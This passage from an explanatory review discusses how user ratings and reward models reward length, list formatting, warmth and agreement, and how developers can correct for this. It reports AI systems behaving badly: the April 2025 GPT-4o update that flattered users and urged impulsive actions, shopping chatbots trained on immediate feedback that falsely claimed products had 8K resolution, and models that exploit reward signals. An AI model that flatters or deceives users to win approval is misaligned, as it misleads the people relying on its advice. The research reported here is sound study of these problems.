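Length, lists and refusals were among the features most strongly related to the scores, although the survey had no questions about them. People also perceived longer answers as more factual and informative. That perception had almost no relation to the density of numbers and names, which Chen and colleagues used as a rough measure of information.

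Participants who said they cared more about a quality still gave higher scores to models that other participants had perceived as strong on it. But stated priorities did not reliably predict how strongly people's scores were related to the researchers' own text measures of those qualities. Requests about length were more informative, since participants who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations rewarded length less.

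Rewarding length may often be sensible, because the median answer had only 57 words and a longer one could easily contain more useful information. When participants compared two answers from the same model later in a conversation, the effect of length fell to 1.84 points. Length was not randomized and the models dated from late 2023, so the figure of 5.56 is not a reliable estimate of how much padding would raise a current system's ratings.

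Oprea and Bâra found much weaker effects in an older Anthropic dataset, which has 160,800 training pairs of answers. The preferred answers averaged 956 characters and the rejected ones 940. Positive sentiment (0.017) and polite phrases (−0.007) had almost no correlation with whether people chose an answer, and refusals were about equally common in both groups. A developer training on these data would have little reason to expect politeness alone to be rewarded.

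Differences in data and method explain some of the apparent disagreement between the two studies. Most pairs in the Anthropic data contained answers of similar length, so length could have little influence on the choice. Oprea and Bâra also examined each feature separately, while Chen and colleagues adjusted for the others. When Oprea and Bâra gave their best reward model answer length as an extra input, its ability to separate preferred from rejected answers rose from 0.74 to 0.77, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Length may therefore matter in combination with other features even when its average effect is tiny.

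### Reward models and rankings

A reward model can give a feature more weight than people do. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote a language model's answers to increase one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness. They compared reward models' preferences with the majority verdict of three people on each pair of answers. The two conflicted in 39.4% of cases overall, in more than half of cases for jargon and vagueness, and in about 15% for lists.

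The original training data contained hints of these preferences. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one answer contained jargon, people chose it 54.4% of the time. When only one used a list or similar structure, they chose it 65.5% of the time. By the Bradley–Terry formula, these percentages correspond to bonuses of about 0.18 and 0.64 points. Even the smaller bonus can change a system a great deal, because training can reward the feature in every answer, and the trained model may then use it constantly even though only a slight majority of people preferred it.

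The same arithmetic applies to ranking. Suppose one system's answers are better by 0.3 points, but its rival gains 0.64 by formatting everything as lists. The rival then leads by 0.34 points and wins 58% of comparisons. More votes would only make the wrong order look more certain. The example attributes all of the 65.5% to lists, but structured answers may also have been better in other ways, and some readers have good reason to prefer a list.

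Using a language model as the judge instead of people does not solve the problem. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests, language models preferred the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The human figure is surprisingly low, given the experiments in which users preferred a chatbot that took their side. But the flattery in these tests included lines such as "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!", which may be easier to dismiss than support in a quarrel.

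### From preferences to trait ratings

These datasets record general preferences, and none of them uses the questionnaires on competence, benevolence and integrity. The difference matters because someone can reasonably prefer a list that is easier to read, but they would be misusing a cue if they concluded from the list that the advisor was more honest.

Some evidence suggests that general impressions influence narrower judgements. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers answers that a model had written for a different prompt. These answers were irrelevant, but their facts were no less accurate. Crowdworkers still marked more factual errors in them, although they had been told to judge facts independently of the request. This resembles the halo effect in workers' ratings of their supervisors.

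Chen and colleagues' data partly suggest the opposite. When people explained why they had chosen an answer, each reason was related to their rating of the answer on that same quality (0.20 to 0.58) and hardly at all to their ratings on the other qualities (0.00 to 0.07). So people can distinguish between qualities when a survey asks about them separately. One of the seven qualities, factuality, is close to competence, but none was about whose interests the system served.

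A feature that raises general preferences is therefore worth testing with trait ratings, but its effect on those ratings may be quite different in size. Conversely, higher benevolence ratings after a successful robot mission do not show that people give more thumbs up when they succeed.

The general reasoning about optimisation applies to training more safely than the specific numbers do. If a developer rewarded a system for agreement with "This AI assistant has my best interests in mind", training would favour the easiest way to make users agree. Serving their interests better is one way, but expressing sympathy, which raised the skincare advisor's caring score, could be much easier.

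### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, because a thumbs down usually means something went wrong, but that it can also favour agreeable answers.

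The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In the worked example, adding a second signal changes the combined weights on quality and agreement, even if the first signal is unchanged. A signal that looks helpful when tested alone can therefore shift the balance toward agreement when it is combined with other changes.

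It is uncertain how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to the sycophancy. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report on a version of the update without the new signal. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent information. The case is strong evidence that a sycophantic system can pass a company's checks, but weaker evidence that user feedback caused the sycophancy.

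Before the launch, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users, with good results. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy, and the company trusted the users' response. The user test and the new training signal both relied on users' approval, so they shared a weakness: if people approve of answers that agree with them, a sycophantic model will do well on both.

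The timing of the feedback added to the problem. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company's first statement, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. A user can press thumbs up right after reading that they were right to quarrel with a friend, but the rating does not record any later damage to the friendship.

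User feedback also seems to have helped expose the mistake. OpenAI monitored early use and internal signals, including feedback, for two days after the full release and concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Complaints from many people who have used a system for several days can contain information that a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on one answer does not.

### Does training for warmth reduce accuracy?

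The last row of the worked example depends on the assumption that making a system warmer makes it less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, tested this on five models, from a small version of Llama to GPT-4o. They collected 3,667 pairs of messages from real conversations, rewrote the AI answers in a warmer style with the same content, and trained each model to write like the warmer versions.

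The warm models made more mistakes on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models had error rates of between 4% and 35%, and the training raised these by 7.43 percentage points on average. The gap in error rates was 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness. It was about 11 points when users stated a false belief along with the question, so the warm models were also more sycophantic.

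Extra training alone is unlikely to explain the damage. The team also trained two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style, and their error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than those of the original models. Warm answers were also shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase in errors only to 6.99 points. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, had a smaller and less consistent effect.

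Ibrahim and colleagues trained the models to imitate warm examples, without using anyone's ratings or rewarding correct answers. A developer who rewarded warmth and accuracy together might get both. The study supports the assumption that warmth can reduce accuracy, but it did not test whether people would rate the warm models more highly.

That effect would depend on whether users noticed the extra mistakes. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, people who never learned the right answers gave similar reliability ratings to advisors with very different records. Such users would lower their ratings of a warm model only slightly for its errors.

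Ordinary capability tests might not reveal the problem either. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. A developer who looked only at those tests and at users' approval could conclude that the extra warmth had not made the models worse.

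## How can ratings be made to carry more relevant information?

Developers can help users notice relevant cues, ask for ratings later, or correct the scores in the analysis. They can also measure some of the advisor's traits directly instead of asking users. Each remedy has drawbacks, and researchers have tested some of them only on simulated users.

### Warning users about bias

Xiao and Benbasat (2015), in *Designing Warning Messages for Detecting Biased Online Product Recommendations*, ran an online experiment on warnings about shopping advisors that favour the seller. They used signal detection theory, which distinguishes hits, where a user identifies a biased advisor, from false alarms, where a user calls an unbiased advisor biased. The hit rate alone would be misleading, because a user who suspected every advisor would score 100%.

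A simple warning led shoppers to detect bias more often when it was present, but also to report it more often when it was absent. When the warning also explained how to check for bias, correct detections rose and false alarms fell, particularly if the message emphasised what shoppers could lose by ignoring this advice.

The table uses invented rates to show why this matters for ratings. In this example, every user who suspects bias takes two points off their benevolence rating. Sensitivity, or d′, measures how well users tell the two advisors apart. It equals z(hits) − z(false alarms), where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve.

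| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | Loss for the biased advisor | Loss for the unbiased advisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 30% | 10% | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Simple warning | 53% | 25% | 0.75 | 1.06 | 0.50 |
| Warning with advice | 60% | 8% | 1.66 | 1.20 | 0.16 |

The simple warning makes these users more suspicious but no better at telling the advisors apart. An honest company that warned its users would lose 0.50 points, nearly as much as a biased rival that gave no warning.

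Checking for bias takes time, and some people won't do it. According to UBC News, biased recommendations were more likely to mislead shoppers who did no further research, even when the site had warned them to do some. In the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues, a warning and "Sponsored" labels raised the share of people who reported bias from 22.3% to 39.9%, but most people still reported none.

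Warnings can also change ratings without protecting users. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to take their side. A banner saying that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. A banner saying that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong lowered moral trust by 0.18 standard deviations and performance trust by 0.11, but it did not reliably make people less convinced that they were right or more willing to repair the relationship.

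The lower trust ratings were a small improvement. However, every participant talked to the sycophantic chatbot, so Ibrahim and colleagues could not test whether the same banner would lower the ratings of an honest chatbot just as much. A warning can even raise trust. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), an exploratory study, some participants took disclaimers about AI as a sign that the system was honest.

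### Rating after the consequences

A user who rates a conversation as soon as it ends has to guess how the advice will turn out, and the advisor can influence that guess. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, proposed asking for the rating after the user has seen the consequences. In a simplified form, they compare two values:

foresight value = Σ b(s)·U(s)

hindsight value = Σ P(s)·U(s)

Here s is a possible state of the world, U(s) is how good the user's decision would be in s, b(s) is the probability the user assigns to s after the conversation, and P(s) is a probability of s that the conversation cannot change.

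Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution. A suitable one is worth 1 to them and an unsuitable one −1. A chatbot falsely says that a particular television has 8K, and the shopper becomes 90% sure that it does, though the real probability is 10%. The foresight value, which uses the shopper's belief, is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, while the hindsight value, which uses the real probability, is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. Training on the foresight value therefore rewards the false claim.

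Waiting for real consequences would be slow and could expose people to harm, so Liang and colleagues simulated the consequences. A large language model played a shopper who talked to a chatbot, chose a product and learned whether it met the shopper's requirements. The model then gave feedback, which the team used to train the chatbot. Satisfaction scores rose for chatbots trained on immediate feedback, while their shoppers' results got worse. One of these chatbots claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when none of the options did.

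The team then tested two trained chatbots with 200 people, who rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirements. True utility was 0 if they bought nothing and −1 if they bought an unsuitable product. If they bought a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price they paid.

| Chatbot's training | Immediate rating (1–5) | Hindsight rating (1–5) | True utility | Regretted the purchase |
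|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Simulated hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The chatbots received almost identical immediate ratings, although one served people much better. Their hindsight ratings differed by more than a point. Immediate ratings of the chatbot trained on hindsight did correlate with true utility, so such ratings can be informative when an advisor describes the products truthfully.

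Simulated consequences may be wrong. Liang and colleagues argue that such errors give a chatbot no incentive to deceive, because nothing it tells the user can change the simulation. A poor simulation could still teach it to recommend the wrong product. Liang and colleagues also expect the method to need adapting when consequences unfold over several stages. Hindsight gave no further information to participants who bought nothing, so they would not have found out if a chatbot had talked them out of a good purchase.

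Guessing success from users' reactions can fail badly. In *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a small language model learned from attempts that another system had judged successful, based on simulated users' replies. When the model learned from true outcomes instead, it averaged about 62 on a test after 14 days. With the reply-based judgements, two of five runs reached 55 and 57, but the other three fell to between 0 and 3 on the first day and never recovered. In those three runs, the judging system had labelled as successes between one and three polite goodbyes from users who had given up.

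### Outcome information without outcome bias

Later ratings contain more information about the advice, but they are also open to outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by its result. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey of over 2,000 people, repeated Baron and Hershey's experiment on this bias. Participants rated a doctor's decision to operate from −3 (very bad) to 3 (excellent). The average was 1.66 when the operation succeeded and 0.88 when the patient died, even though the successful operation had carried an 8% risk of death and the fatal one only 2%. Participants already knew these risks, so a single death was almost no evidence about the quality of the decision.

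The bias distorts average ratings less than individual ones. Suppose users give 6 out of 7 when advice works and 3 when it fails. An advisor that succeeds 80% of the time will average 5.4, and one that succeeds 60% of the time will average 4.8. The better advisor ranks higher, provided both handle equally difficult requests from similar users.

Rare disasters are harder to capture in ratings. If an advisor's recommendations work for 98% of users, who rate it 6, and ruin the other 2%, who give it the lowest score of 1, its average is 5.9. It would rank above a cautious advisor that everyone rates at 5.5.

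Researchers can separate outcome information from outcome bias by varying the quality of the advice and its result independently. Some participants would get sound advice that fails by chance, others would get poor advice that happens to work, and everyone would learn which advice was sound. The difference in ratings between sound and poor advice would then show whether ratings follow quality, and the difference in ratings between good and bad results would measure the bias.

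Companies can't experimentally vary their customers' luck, but they can ask for one rating when users learn whether the advice was correct and another after the consequences. In Liang and colleagues' human study, buyers learned in hindsight whether the product met a stated requirement. The chatbot could have told them this, so the lower hindsight ratings were mostly deserved. Developers who simulate consequences could also show evaluators several possible results of the same advice, so that one unlucky result doesn't dominate the rating.

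### Adjusting for what users did

An analyst can record how well each user performed, what they thought before the advice and whether they followed it, then adjust the ratings for these differences. The analysis of the reconnaissance missions used two of these, performance and compliance, to study what affected ratings. But adjusting for anything the advisor influenced can remove credit the advisor earned.

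Suppose ratings rise by 2 points as users' share of correct decisions goes from 0% to 100%. One version of an advisor explains its advice, which raises its users' share of correct decisions from 70% to 90% and therefore its average rating by 0.4 points. Adjusting for correct decisions would remove this difference, even though the explanations helped users. A better adjustment would use users' scores on a skill test taken before they saw any advice.

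Recording users' own answers before they see the advice also makes it possible to tell whether they gave high ratings to an advisor that was right or to one that merely agreed with them. Cases in which the advisor corrected a user's mistake are the most informative, because the advice was accurate but differed from the user's answer. This method requires questions with known answers, and users may find it annoying to answer first.

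Whether people followed the advice needs careful handling in the analysis, because those who ignored it may have distrusted the advisor from the start. Reporting their ratings separately is informative, but it doesn't make them comparable with the ratings of people who followed the advice.

### Checking whether answers are stable

Some ratings may contain no judgement to correct. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched two public datasets for people who had rated the same or similar material more than once. In one, a person rated the same exchange of greetings three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In the other, people rated how harmful requests were. When two requests meant the same thing but were worded differently, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of pairs.

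The more consistent half of raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average, and removing the other half reversed the majority verdict for 18.6% of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether this filtering leads to better reward models. Part of the difference may come from the scale, because someone who gives nearly every request 100 has little room to be inconsistent. A filter for consistency could therefore favour strict raters over careful ones.

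Ratings can also be stable without being accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a person who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass a consistency test, even if the developer meant something else. A user who always gives warm advisors a high benevolence rating will pass too. Repeating questions can expose ratings that are close to random, but it can't detect users who misuse cues consistently.

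Testing raters' consistency need not add much work, since Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating only a small subset of items. Screening raters by their demographic, ideological or psychological characteristics would be a poor substitute, because those characteristics explained little or none of their inconsistency.

### Giving less weight to doubtful choices

Instead of discarding a person's answers, developers can trust some of them less. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, added a rationality parameter, β, to the Bradley–Terry formula:

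P(A preferred to B) = σ(β·(r_A − r_B))

When β is close to 0, the formula treats the choice as little better than a coin toss, so the reward model learns almost nothing from it. Developers normally use the same β for every comparison. Horter and colleagues set it separately for each one:

β = σ(k·(θ − D))

D is a language model's estimate of the probability that a cognitive bias influenced the choice. The threshold θ determines how large D must be before the choice loses much of its weight, β, and k determines how sharply the weight falls. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, a choice with D = 0.2 gets a β of 0.95, and one with D = 0.8 gets 0.05. If the chosen answer scores 1 point more than the other, the formula gives the choice a probability of 72% when D = 0.2 and 51% when D = 0.8.

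The method was tested on questions that had one correct answer and one typical of a known bias. Simulated raters preferred the biased answer three times out of four. The model chose the correct answer 42.4% of the time before this training, less than 2% of the time after training with a fixed β, and 67.6% of the time after training with a varying β.

The method depends on a judge that can recognise the bias. Accuracy improved by more than 80 percentage points for all 21 types of bias that the judge identified at least 85% of the time, but by no more than one point for the four types on which it was close to guessing. The tests covered errors such as anchoring and the sunk cost fallacy, not a preference for warmth or agreement. Language models used as judges have preferred sycophantic answers more often than people did, so they may be poor at spotting a bias towards agreement.

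### When one correction creates another problem

If training stops rewarding one irrelevant feature, the model may learn to exploit another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small version of Llama with a reward model and penalised long answers. The table compares training with no penalty to training with the strongest penalty.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
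|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty made answers shorter, as intended, but the model became more confident and less accurate. One likely reason is that expressions of doubt take up words, so cutting them shortens an answer and makes it sound surer. Without the penalty, training left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused both changes. The extra confidence may not have caused the loss of accuracy, because shorter answers could have reduced accuracy in some other way. Sycophancy did not change significantly, and accuracy on a standard multiple-choice test stayed the same.

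Developers can easily miss this kind of substitution because they often check a correction on a fixed collection of answers, where a method that subtracts the effect of length succeeds almost by definition. The trained model then writes new answers with different features. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score based only on the fixed collection can reliably distinguish a successful correction from a substitution, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every answer. None of the 30 published works they reviewed reported enough evidence to rule out substitution.

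One recommended check is to optimise at least two different starting models against the corrected reward, then measure the length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness of the new answers. This takes more computing and detects changes only in the features measured. For instance, a developer who removed the effect of warmth from benevolence ratings would need to check whether the next model had become more agreeable instead.

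### Measuring traits without asking users

Competence is often the easiest trait to measure directly, by counting correct answers to questions like those users ask, and satisfaction can then be measured separately. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) measured the two separately when it used records from an AI health coach to estimate the effect of always using the coach's tools instead of never using them. The estimated objective score improved for three of four types of user, but satisfaction fell for two of those three, a conflict that a single combined score could have hidden.

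Testers can measure loyalty by changing who benefits from the advice. Suppose they send a shopping assistant the same 200 requests twice, first with product A as the sponsored option and then with product B. If the assistant recommends A 140 times in the first round and 80 times in the second, sponsorship has shifted 30% of its recommendations. Testers can measure part of integrity the same way, by asking the same question on behalf of users with opposite opinions and checking whether the facts in the answer change.

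Such tests can miss harmful behaviour, as standard tests did with the therapy chatbot. A developer also has an interest in passing its own tests, which is a reason to let an independent party choose and run them.

The results reach users only if somebody passes them on. The Trustworthiness Assessment Model includes a second level, where one party's assessment becomes a cue for the next. For example, a certifier examines a system and issues a label, and a user who has never tried the system relies on it. Schlicker and colleagues note that someone who judges a system by their own experience and someone who judges it by its certificate may reach different conclusions.

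The model's four conditions (relevance, availability, detection and utilisation) then apply to the label as well. A certificate for medical accuracy is relevant to competence, but a user who takes it as proof that the advisor has no sponsors is misusing it. If a certifier relies partly on average user ratings, new users who rely on the certificate can also mistake earlier users' impressions of a friendly tone for independent evidence about the advisor.

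### Is it paternalistic to discount a rating?

A developer that gives less weight to people's stated preferences replaces their judgement with its own. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model decide which human choices to trust risks paternalism. They reply that their method reinterprets choices only in situations where long-running psychological research has shown that people choose less rationally. They add that passing human biases on to a system would also harm users, because they may accept its answers with little questioning.

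This reply is convincing when a question has a correct answer that the rater would accept after seeing the reasoning. It is less convincing for matters of value. Filtering for consistent raters made harm judgements stricter, and someone with more permissive views could fairly object that the developer had removed people like them. Ghafouri and colleagues say that choosing whose judgements count is a political question.

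The objection is also weaker when the rating is a claim about the advisor. Users are the best authority on whether they enjoyed a conversation, but they may be wrong that a chatbot has no hidden sponsor, and correcting that claim does not override any wish of theirs. Hindsight ratings avoid much of the difficulty because users revise their own opinions after learning more. Somebody must still decide which consequences to show and how long to wait, so developers who use these ratings should disclose those choices.
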